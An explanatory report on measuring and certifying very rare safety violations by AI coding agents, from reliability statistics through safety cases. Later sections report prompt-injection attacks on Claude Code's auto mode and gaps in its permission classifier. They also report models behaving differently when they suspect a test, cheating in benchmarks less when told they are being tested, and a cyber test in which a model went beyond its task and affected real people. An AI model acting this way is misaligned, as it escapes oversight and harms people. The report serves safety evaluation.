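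The other way is to combine several programs and multiply their failure rates, which requires them to fail independently. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify independence at very low failure rates without testing the combination for as long as they would have to test a single ultra-reliable program. The same problem applies to a coding agent with a checker. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden deletion in 1 episode in 1,000 and the checker is supposed to miss 1 attempt in 1,000, for a combined rate of 1 in a million. To confirm the checker's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes, the laboratory needs to see it catch 2,995 of them without a miss. Collecting that many mistakes takes about 3 million episodes, as many as it would take to test the pair directly.

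According to Littlewood and Strigini, if software has run for some time without failing and the assessor has no other information about it, there is an even chance that it will run for the same length of time again before failing. Establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of operation without a failure. For the coding agent, 29,956 clean episodes give an even chance of getting through the next 29,956, or about 11 days of the company's work. The chance of a whole year without a violation is 3%.

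A developer's good record provides only limited evidence that its next agent will meet the requirement. If the developer has used the same method for five agents and all five met the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the sixth an 86% chance of meeting it (6 ÷ 7). Even that figure holds only if the new agent resembles the old ones in every way that matters.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a failure rate at which testing stops working, although people sometimes cite these arguments as proof that it stops at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. Faster computers have made far larger tests possible, and thousands of copies of an AI agent can work at once. With 10,000 copies, the 30 million episodes for the company's catastrophic ceiling would take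 about two months and, at $1 each, cost $30 million. Littlewood and Strigini point out that as tests get cheaper to run, the main doubts shift to other parts of the test, such as whether the test equipment and the grader are trustworthy. For the coding agent, testers are likely to run out of different scenarios before they run out of computing power.

### What earlier evidence can add

The calculations so far leave out anything known before the test, such as the record of an earlier version. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. Before the test, the assessor states how likely each possible violation rate is (the prior), then updates the prior with the results. But few experts can honestly describe their beliefs about every possible rate, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the software look safer than it is.

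Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the expert. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe a version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* in which the expert makes one statement, such as "I am 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.0005". The method then finds the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that statement. Before any testing, these are a 99% chance that the rate is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the software always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore about 0.0105, roughly twenty times the upper bound the expert stated.

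A short test changes this greatly, because software that always fails could not have handled any demands. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case probability falls to 0.00057. Longer tests bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below, because the expert said nothing about lower rates.

A prior belief can reduce the testing that the coding agent needs. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the agent's violation rate is at most 1 in 20,000. After 10,000 clean episodes, a third of the usual number, the highest probability of a violation in the next episode that is consistent with this belief is about 1 in 18,500, which is well within the limit. This figure averages over the engineer's remaining uncertainty, so it is not a 95% upper bound on the violation rate. The engineer also needs a reason to be 90% sure. Testing an earlier version to that level would have taken 46,051 clean episodes,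 and someone would still have to show that the new version is no worse. The method mostly saves work when a company updates an agent often and changes little each time.

Failure-free tests can justify more confidence in software that might be perfect, because a long run without failures makes perfection increasingly likely. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably believe that a simple program with some formal proof of correctness might be perfect. That could apply to the small program that blocks deletions outside the project folder, but hardly to the agent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) similarly distinguishes simple reactor protection software, which might contain no faults, from self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning.

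Salako and Zhao also found that a long clean test can reduce confidence. In their example, an assessor is initially 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000, and suspects that the test results may be correlated. Confidence rises with each clean demand at first but eventually falls, because an extremely long clean record starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or the grader is missing failures. Confidence does not fall if the assessor also believes the software might be perfect.

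A failure can undo most of the benefit of prior evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares an ordinary Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, with the conservative method, which uses only a few facts from the same prior. The goal was to be about 99% sure that software would handle its next 46 demands.

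| Failures so far | Total demands, ordinary calculation | Total demands, conservative calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

In some cases no amount of further testing is enough. If the assessor's confidence rests only on the possibility that the software is perfect, the first failure rules that out, and the most pessimistic remaining belief is that the software nearly always fails. The company could face this if its blocking program lets one forbidden deletion through. It would then need other evidence that the program rarely fails, such as a record of similar programs that had faults but still rarely failed, before more clean tests could raise the assessor's confidence.

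## What can be claimed about violations too rare to appear in testing?

The company's ceiling on catastrophic violations is 1 in 10 million episodes, which would take about 30 million clean episodes to test directly. Since 2025, researchers have adapted several statistical methods to estimate such low rates from far fewer samples. These methods require stronger assumptions than counting clean episodes, and nearly all of the estimates are for single answers rather than long agent episodes. The company will therefore also need other evidence about its rarest violations, such as proof that the agent cannot reach the backups.

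### Forecasting from the riskiest test cases

An ordinary test records only whether a model misbehaved. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close it came. For each query in a test, they calculate the probability that the query produces the forbidden behavior. That probability may be one in a million, so that the behavior never appears in the test, but it still helps to predict what the worst query will do when there are many more of them. The method has four steps:

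1. Draw test queries from the same population as the queries in real use, and measure the probability p of the behavior for each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. The highest score among n queries should be near the level that one query in n exceeds, which is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a. Converting back gives the forecast, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

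The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. It implies that −ln p(n) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the line for the coding agent puts the riskiest of 100 tasks at a violation probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 tasks at 1 in 10,000. Here −ln p(n) falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in tasks.

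| Number of tasks | Forecast violation probability of the riskiest task |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A test of 1,000 tasks would almost certainly have found no violations, yet the worst of the year's million tasks is forecast to go wrong about one time in 15. A pass threshold usually limits the average violation rate over all tasks, not the rate on the worst one. Jones and colleagues can also forecast the chance of at least one violation in n queries by combining the measured probabilities with the extended line.

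The main test of the method used requests to Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances, with forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test set contained. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of query counts and models, 72% were that close, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), and 34% of forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250) and was too low in 72% of cases.

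Most of these probabilities were for one fixed harmful sentence. Calculating such a probability takes little compute, but it ignores every other wording of the same instructions. The tests of misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, used multiple-choice questions. A deletion differs from both because an agent can carry it out with many different commands after many different histories.

The forecast also fails if real use contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If database migrations make up 1 in 50,000 of the coding agent's tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will probably include none, and the fitted line will not account for them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically that the forecast can then be far too low. It was also too low for all eleven language models in the paper's experiment, which measured the probability that a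 response to a real user prompt marked as toxic begins with an offensive word. The paper proposes training models so that their worst risks are easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but only in a model built for studying jailbreaks and in a simple grid world with rare traps.

### Making violations common and correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by running a modified system in which the event is common. Each violating run then counts only as much as it should, according to how likely the original system was to produce it:

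estimated rate = (1 ÷ N) × sum over violating runs of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the modified version)

Suppose that at one step the coding agent can run a harmless command, delete the wrong folder or overwrite the wrong folder. Its true violation rate is 1 in 10,000. The table compares two modified versions of the agent that each break the rule about half the time.

| Command | Original agent | Version A | Weight in A | Version B | Weight in B |
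|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99.99% | 50% | not counted | about 50% | not counted |
| Deletes the wrong folder | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Overwrites the wrong folder | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.0001% | 80 |

In 1,000 runs of version A, about 500 break the rule, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. With the original agent, 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of containing no violation.

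Version B almost never overwrites anything. In 999 tests out of 1,000, the laboratory sees only deletions and estimates a rate of 1 in 50,000, one-fifth of the true rate. In the remaining test, an overwrite occurs, and its weight of 80 raises the estimate to about 8%. The average estimate over all tests equals the true rate, but nearly every individual test makes Version B look safer than it is.

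In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the modified version by activation steering, which adds a direction associated with harmful answers to the model's internal activations. To keep it close to the original, they tune the strength of the steering, blend the two models' word probabilities, and can let the original model take over after the first few words. They tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. But each direct estimate used 10,000 samples, which at that rate contain only about one harmful answer, so the comparison is weakest for the rarest behavior.

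Their estimates also show that a rate can depend heavily on wording. Rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobia, without any attempt at a jailbreak, raised the estimated rate for the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. A rate for one fixed request is therefore a poor guide to real use. Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by feeding their estimates for 30% of a set of rephrased requests into an extreme-value forecast, which closely predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. Their forecast uses a measure of harmful answers in general instead of the fixed sentence that Jones and colleagues relied on.

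Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) later retested the steering method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* and found larger errors. On three categories of harmful request, with 1,024 samples each, its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, although the true rates, between 0.25% and 3.8%, were not especially low. Their own method, which leaves the model unmodified, was off by 14% to 26%. It pauses many half-written answers at intervals, copies those that seem likely to end in the forbidden behavior, and drops some of those in crowded, harmless groups. If an answer with a weight of 1 in 1,000 is replaced by ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1 in 10,000, so the total weight stays the same.

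Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a much rarer event, a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The average of repeated runs came within about 1% of the reference value in their best setup. But estimates from single runs varied by more than the rate itself, and about 6% of them were zero. A laboratory that ran the method only once could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

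*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) covers the lowest rates that anyone has checked. Its method retrains the model's weights to make the event common, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The method was tested on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true rate.

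Yang and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an agent that deletes a production database, but they measured far simpler events. Most were the appearance of a particular word, or part of a word, in a text of at most 50 tokens from a small model. They chose such events because the true rate can be calculated independently. They also warn that stable weights in a test do not rule out version B's problem, because a path to the event that the modified model never takes will not appear in the data.

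Long episodes make this problem worse because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the original agent is 5% more likely than the modified one to take each of 200 actions, the episode has a weight of about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.00004. A few episodes would then determine the estimate.

### Approaching the rare event in stages

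Importance sampling by steering or retraining needs access to a model's weights, which outside laboratories rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only the model's responses. It breaks one small probability into several larger ones, a technique engineers use to estimate how often structures fail.

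Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model produce a response of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 prompts and found that the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They varied the prompts behind those responses, keeping only variations that also reached 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the new responses had at least 1,719 tokens, so they repeated the process with that threshold, and then with 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses, because each stage reused the prompts kept from the one before. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one response of that length.

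Across 12 models, the method needed between 200 and 3,700 responses per estimate. Eshra and colleagues compared it with direct sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They do not claim accuracy for much lower probabilities.

The method's main weakness is that its estimates can depend heavily on a second language model, whose vocabulary determines which random strings of tokens the method tries. Replacing that model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore regard the results as controlled comparisons between models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

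The method also needs a measure that rises gradually as the event gets closer. They tested only excessive length and repetition, which have such a measure. A deletion either happens or doesn't, so a laboratory would need to define intermediate stages. The risk levels that Dhodapkar and Pishori used for agents, based on the data an agent has seen and the tools it has used, might work as those stages. But an agent that deletes a database in one unexpected step would skip them all.

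### Replaying real use

OpenAI uses prompts from real conversations to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It samples past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next response. A grader then counts the misbehavior. After the release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real traffic to check the forecast.

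For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds that OpenAI's older tests with deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for a behavior in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

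Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for chat, where engineers can fix many of these differences, but an agent's environment is much harder to copy.

The simulation still counts violations directly, so it is no better than an ordinary test at detecting very rare ones. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a simulation of 1 million conversations would have a 90% chance of missing a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this, which would be importance sampling applied to the inputs, but they have not yet done it.

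### Is there any evidence for long agent episodes?

The closest evidence comes from a second experiment by Williams and colleagues, on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used its coding agent, Codex. They could not let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another language model simulated the responses of its tools. The simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only copies of network services. A model shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

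If a replay of 120,000 sessions contained no forbidden deletion, the upper bound on the rate of such deletions would be about 1 in 40,000 sessions at 95% confidence. This would meet the company's limit of 1 in 10,000 on all violations, but not its ceilings on major, critical or catastrophic ones. The bound would also cover only the last turn of each session, because the earlier turns come from the previous model. That turn can contain many tool calls, but in the replay, a mistake that the new agent would make in the first turn cannot lead to a deletion in the fifth.

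The other methods are further from the coding agent's work.

| Method | Access it needs | Longest behavior tested | Obstacle for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Output probabilities or many repeated runs | One answer | Each task needs its own violation probability |
| Steered model (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | One answer, without separate reasoning | Weights multiply over 200 actions |
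| Copying promising answers (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activations | One answer | The laboratory must save and copy the whole environment |
| Retrained model (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | 50 tokens | Weights multiply over 200 actions |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Responses only | One very long response | No gradual measure of progress towards a deletion |

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers a still narrower case, the probability that random inputs lead a model to one particular next token. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but it requires a second model to play the user, and they have not tested it. As of late 2026, none of these studies had estimated a rare violation rate for complete agent episodes and checked it against the real rate.

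### Can an estimate decide whether an agent passes?

Requiring 30 million independent episodes without a violation limits the chance of passing an unsafe agent to 5%, however the violations arise. The estimation methods offer no such guarantee when they produce a low estimate. Their accuracy is known only for other behaviors, and if the modified agent misses one route to a deletion, the estimate will be low even if the real agent is unsafe.

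A standard could require a safety margin. If the estimates of Yang and colleagues are usually within a factor of 16, an agent would need an estimate of about 1 in 160 million to support a claim of 1 in 10 million. But that factor comes from words in short texts, and nobody knows what it would be for deletions. A laboratory should first have to show that its method correctly estimates the rates of the same agent's more frequent violations, which the laboratory can also count directly.

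High estimates are more informative. Importance sampling and the method of Liu and colleagues both produce estimates that equal the true rate on average and are never negative. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate can exceed 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of tests. An estimate of 2 in a million would therefore justify failing an agent against the ceiling of 1 in 10 million at 95% confidence, provided that the grader is accurate and the test episodes resemble real use. For now, a standard can reasonably use these methods to fail an agent or to find where it needs more testing, but it needs some other basis for passing an agent at the lowest rates.

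### Arguing from more than a rate

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Operators of railways and nuclear plants have long written them. A common format has three parts: a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false; evidence, which consists of facts such as test results; and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim.

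For the coding agent, the top claim might be that it destroys a production database and all its backups at most once in 10 million episodes. The argument could be that such a loss requires an attempted deletion, a failure of the program that blocks such deletions, and a backup that nobody can restore. Each part would have its own evidence, such as a test of the agent, a test of the blocking program and records of practice restorations. A measured violation rate becomes one piece of evidence among several, and an assessor can see which claims lack evidence.

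Traditional safety cases depend on the system staying as its engineers specified it. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training, and that a supplier can update a model without telling the company that uses it. A safety case for an agent therefore has to name the model version and be revised when the version changes.

Customers also need information that only the developer has. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The paper concludes that such a customer would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model, which it could include in its own safety case, but developers do not currently supply these.

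Two assessors can read the same safety case and disagree, which a numeric threshold is meant to prevent. A safety case can also be well written but wrong. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents may look coherent even when no one understands the argument. They propose that whoever approves a deployment should have to explain the case, predict what would follow from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. A standard can reduce disagreement by attaching a numeric test to every part of the argument that a laboratory can measure.

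### Showing that the agent cannot cause the harm

One kind of safety case is based on the claim that a model lacks the ability to do harm. Lee and colleagues cite a template for cyberattacks, in which the main evidence is that the model fails at tasks an attacker would need to perform. This approach suits harms that require rare skill. It becomes harder to use as models improve, and a model may fail a task only because the evaluators did not elicit its full ability. The approach is useless for the coding agent's deletions, because any agent that can edit a program can delete a file.

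An argument from access is more promising. An agent may be capable of deleting a database but lack the credentials to do it. Suppose only 1% of the company's episodes give the agent any route to a production database. The ceiling of 1 violation in 10 million episodes then allows 1 violation per 100,000 episodes with access, and the laboratory can test that with about 300,000 such episodes without a violation, instead of 30 million ordinary ones. If the company removes the route from those episodes too, the claim no longer depends on the agent's behavior.

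Supporting such a claim requires searching for ways the agent could still carry out the deletion. A list of the agent's permissions is a start, but the agent might also find a password in a configuration file, write a script that another program runs later with wider permissions, or ask a colleague or another agent to do the deletion. A security engineer can try each of these from the agent's account. Barrett and colleagues add that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can create a risk. If the agent can change the permission settings or the logs, the evidence that it lacks access is much weaker, and that evidence no longer applies once a user switches the agent to a full-access mode.

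### When barriers fail together

Suppose the agent attempts to delete a production database in 1 episode in 1,000. A blocking program misses 1 attempt in 100, and the backup is unusable in 1 case in 100. Multiplying the three rates gives 1 in 10 million episodes, which is the company's ceiling for catastrophic violations.

That figure assumes that the blocking program and the backup fail independently, but suppose both work from the same list of production databases. When an engineer creates a new database and forgets to add it, the program does not recognize it and the backup service never copies it. One mistake has disabled both barriers. If each barrier fails at rate f, and a share c of its failures come from such a common cause, the chance that both fail is approximately:

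c × f + [(1 − c) × f]²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both barriers fail | Catastrophic losses per million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 5 |
| All | 1% | 10 |

Each barrier on its own fails in 1% of attempts in every row, so testing the two separately would not reveal how the rows differ. The risk doubles if just 1% of the failures have a common cause. If half do, the company can expect five catastrophic losses a year instead of one in ten years.

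Common causes of failure matter less when each barrier guards against a different danger and all of them have to hold. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three such layers for agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. The first checks a plan against the user's intent and the rules, the second checks whether conditions allow the agent to act, and the third controls the execution. If each layer holds 99.9% of the time, the three failure rates add up to 0.3%, so all three layers hold at least 99.7% of the time, however their failures are related. Assuming independence gives almost the same figure, and the system is slightly safer than that if failures tend to coincide, because at least one layer then fails on fewer occasions. Coinciding failures make backup barriers less safe, because harm occurs only when all of them fail on the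 same occasion.

Bensalem and colleagues expect layers to fail together when the same language model runs them. Using different models helps only partly, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer examines the same plan. A barrier that uses no language model, such as a fixed permission, is more likely to fail independently, though the shared list of databases shows that ordinary software failures can also have a common cause.

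The company can avoid assuming independence by relying on one strong barrier. If the agent attempts the deletion in at most 1 episode in 1,000, and the blocking program misses at most 1 in 10,000 of those attempts, the ceiling holds even if every backup fails. Testing each part at 97.5% confidence, which keeps the combined chance of error to at most 5%, takes 3,688 episodes without an attempt and 36,887 attempts that are all blocked. Engineers would have to write those attempts because the agent makes too few of its own, so the claim depends on the written attempts being as hard to block as the agent's.

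## When does a pass in testing stop holding in deployment?

A pass holds only while the agent meets roughly the same situations in use as it met in the test. Suppose the coding agent breaks its rule in 1 of 500 episodes where the user has unsaved edits in the same files, and in 1 of 20,000 other episodes. Weighting the two rates by how often each kind of episode occurs gives the overall rate:

| Share of episodes with unsaved edits | Violations per million episodes | Company's limit of 100 |
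|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | Met |
| 2.5% | 99 | Met |
| 5% | 148 | Exceeded |
| 10% | 245 | Exceeded |

The same agent is well within the limit at 1% and far over it at 10%. A laboratory that assumed 1% could pass an agent unfit for a team whose engineers edit files alongside it all day.

Kaur argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers provoke the behavior, how they score it, what threat they have in mind and how they draw their samples. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that uses a classifier to block dangerous commands without asking the user, and published miss rates for that classifier vary with the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 17% on production traffic and finds a much higher rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*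 (2026), the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with paid testers and 7% of a set of synthetic attacks. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Anthropic improved the classifier between measurements, so the figures don't all describe the same version, but they show that an adversarial test doesn't always produce the highest miss rate.

### Fixing the mix

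A standard can base its mix of test episodes on records of real use. The company would sort a random sample of past episodes by kind, and the laboratory would test each kind in proportion to its share of the sample or weight the results afterwards. But these records describe the work people gave the previous agent, and people tend to give a better agent harder work.

The records should include settings as well as tasks. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A test with the checks switched on would not cover those sessions. A standard should also give little credit for human approval. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands researchers inserted into their sessions. They caught about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

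Setting a separate ceiling for each kind of episode makes the result less sensitive to the mix. Suppose the standard allows 1 violation in 2,000 episodes with unsaved edits and 1 in 20,000 in the rest. An agent within both ceilings commits at most 95 violations per million episodes, as long as no more than 10% of its episodes involve unsaved edits. Showing that an agent meets both ceilings at 95% confidence takes 5,990 episodes with unsaved edits and 59,914 others, all without a violation. That is about twice as many as a single test of the overall limit would need, but the certificate then covers every customer within that 10% limit, and customers can check their own share. The agent in the table, with its rate of 1 in 500, would have practically no chance of passing the test on unsaved edits.

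The laboratory should also keep its episodes secret and regularly replace some of them, because test material leaks into training data. It can check that the replacements are about as hard by running the old and new episodes on the same agent.

### When someone else chooses the input

Weighting by frequency makes sense for unsaved edits because how often they turn up doesn't depend on how badly the agent handles them. But an attacker who plants instructions in a file or web page looks for the situation the agent handles worst, and can then use it every time. An agent therefore has no fixed violation rate against attackers, and a laboratory can only measure its rate against a particular set of attacks.

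Two results for Claude Code from the summer of 2026 show how far apart such rates can be. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could make the agent do something irreversible and harmful, such as leaking sensitive data. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The attacks can work, since 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of Codex.

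On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he ran three variants five times each, and each variant succeeded in 60% to 80% of its runs. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four successes.

Chance does not explain the difference. The upper bound on the success rate in the 720 attempts is about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, and about 4% if repeated runs of a scenario added no information. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The two tests used different attacks. Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to Opus 5 but not adapted to it, whereas Rehberger built his for the product he was attacking.

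Rehberger's figure also covers only variants of a single idea, so it does not describe attacks in general. He called the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive". Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed. He paraphrased its position as being that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and is not a security guarantee. A buyer who saw only the 0.00% could easily have thought that auto mode did guarantee security.

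### Limits stated as effort

Since the success rate depends on how hard the attacker tries, a standard can limit that rate at a stated level of effort. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The slower rise suggests that some targets withstand many more attempts than others. A laboratory therefore can't calculate the success rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one.

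Testers can also measure effort in experts' time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looks for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AISI's experts needed minutes for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement, though every system they tested remained vulnerable.

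Kaur explains why the time attackers take to break a system is the more useful measure here. A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the same attackers would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team breaks 90% of safe and unsafe agents alike, its failure is no evidence of whether the agent is safe. When experts eventually break every system, a regulator learns little from whether they succeeded and much more from how long they took.

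A standard might require that a two-person expert team succeed in at most 1 in 10 campaigns, given 40 hours per campaign, full knowledge of the safeguards and help from a current AI model. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 29 independent campaigns without a success, or 1,160 team hours. Each condition matters. For example, a team without documentation of the safeguards may spend most of its 40 hours learning what a better-informed attacker already knows.

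Unlike an accident rate, this kind of limit can stop holding once someone publishes an attack. The 40 hours are the time it takes to find an attack, and everyone else can copy a published one in minutes. The standard therefore also has to require that the agent resist attacks already in circulation, and the laboratory has to repeat that part of the test whenever a serious new attack appears.

### When the model suspects a test

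An agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose the coding agent breaks its rule in 1 of 50,000 episodes when it suspects a test and in 1 of 2,000 when it does not. It suspects a test in 90% of laboratory episodes and 5% of real ones.

| | Share of episodes in which the agent suspects a test | Violations per million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 90% | 68 |
| Real use | 5% | 476 |

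The agent meets the limit of 100 in the laboratory, with a result of 68, but its result in use is almost five times the limit. Running more laboratory episodes would only make the laboratory estimate more precise.

Recent models often consider that they may be in a test. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure does not measure how often this affected the model's behavior. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge model scored how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. In 43% of transcripts, the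 score was high enough to connect that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the system card barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behavior, in either direction or size. The objection is a serious one for thresholds. In the example above, the 90% is harmless if both violation rates are the same.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that telling one model it was being tested made it cheat less. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs in a test environment that offers an easy way to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in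 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used a single environment. A laboratory can still copy the design by running the same tasks with and without such cues and holding the agent to the worse result, although this covers only the cues the laboratory has thought of.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its observed failure rate too high. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with a live internet connection and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reports that the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found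 that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. A developer could argue that the model would have behaved better if it had known the targets were real.

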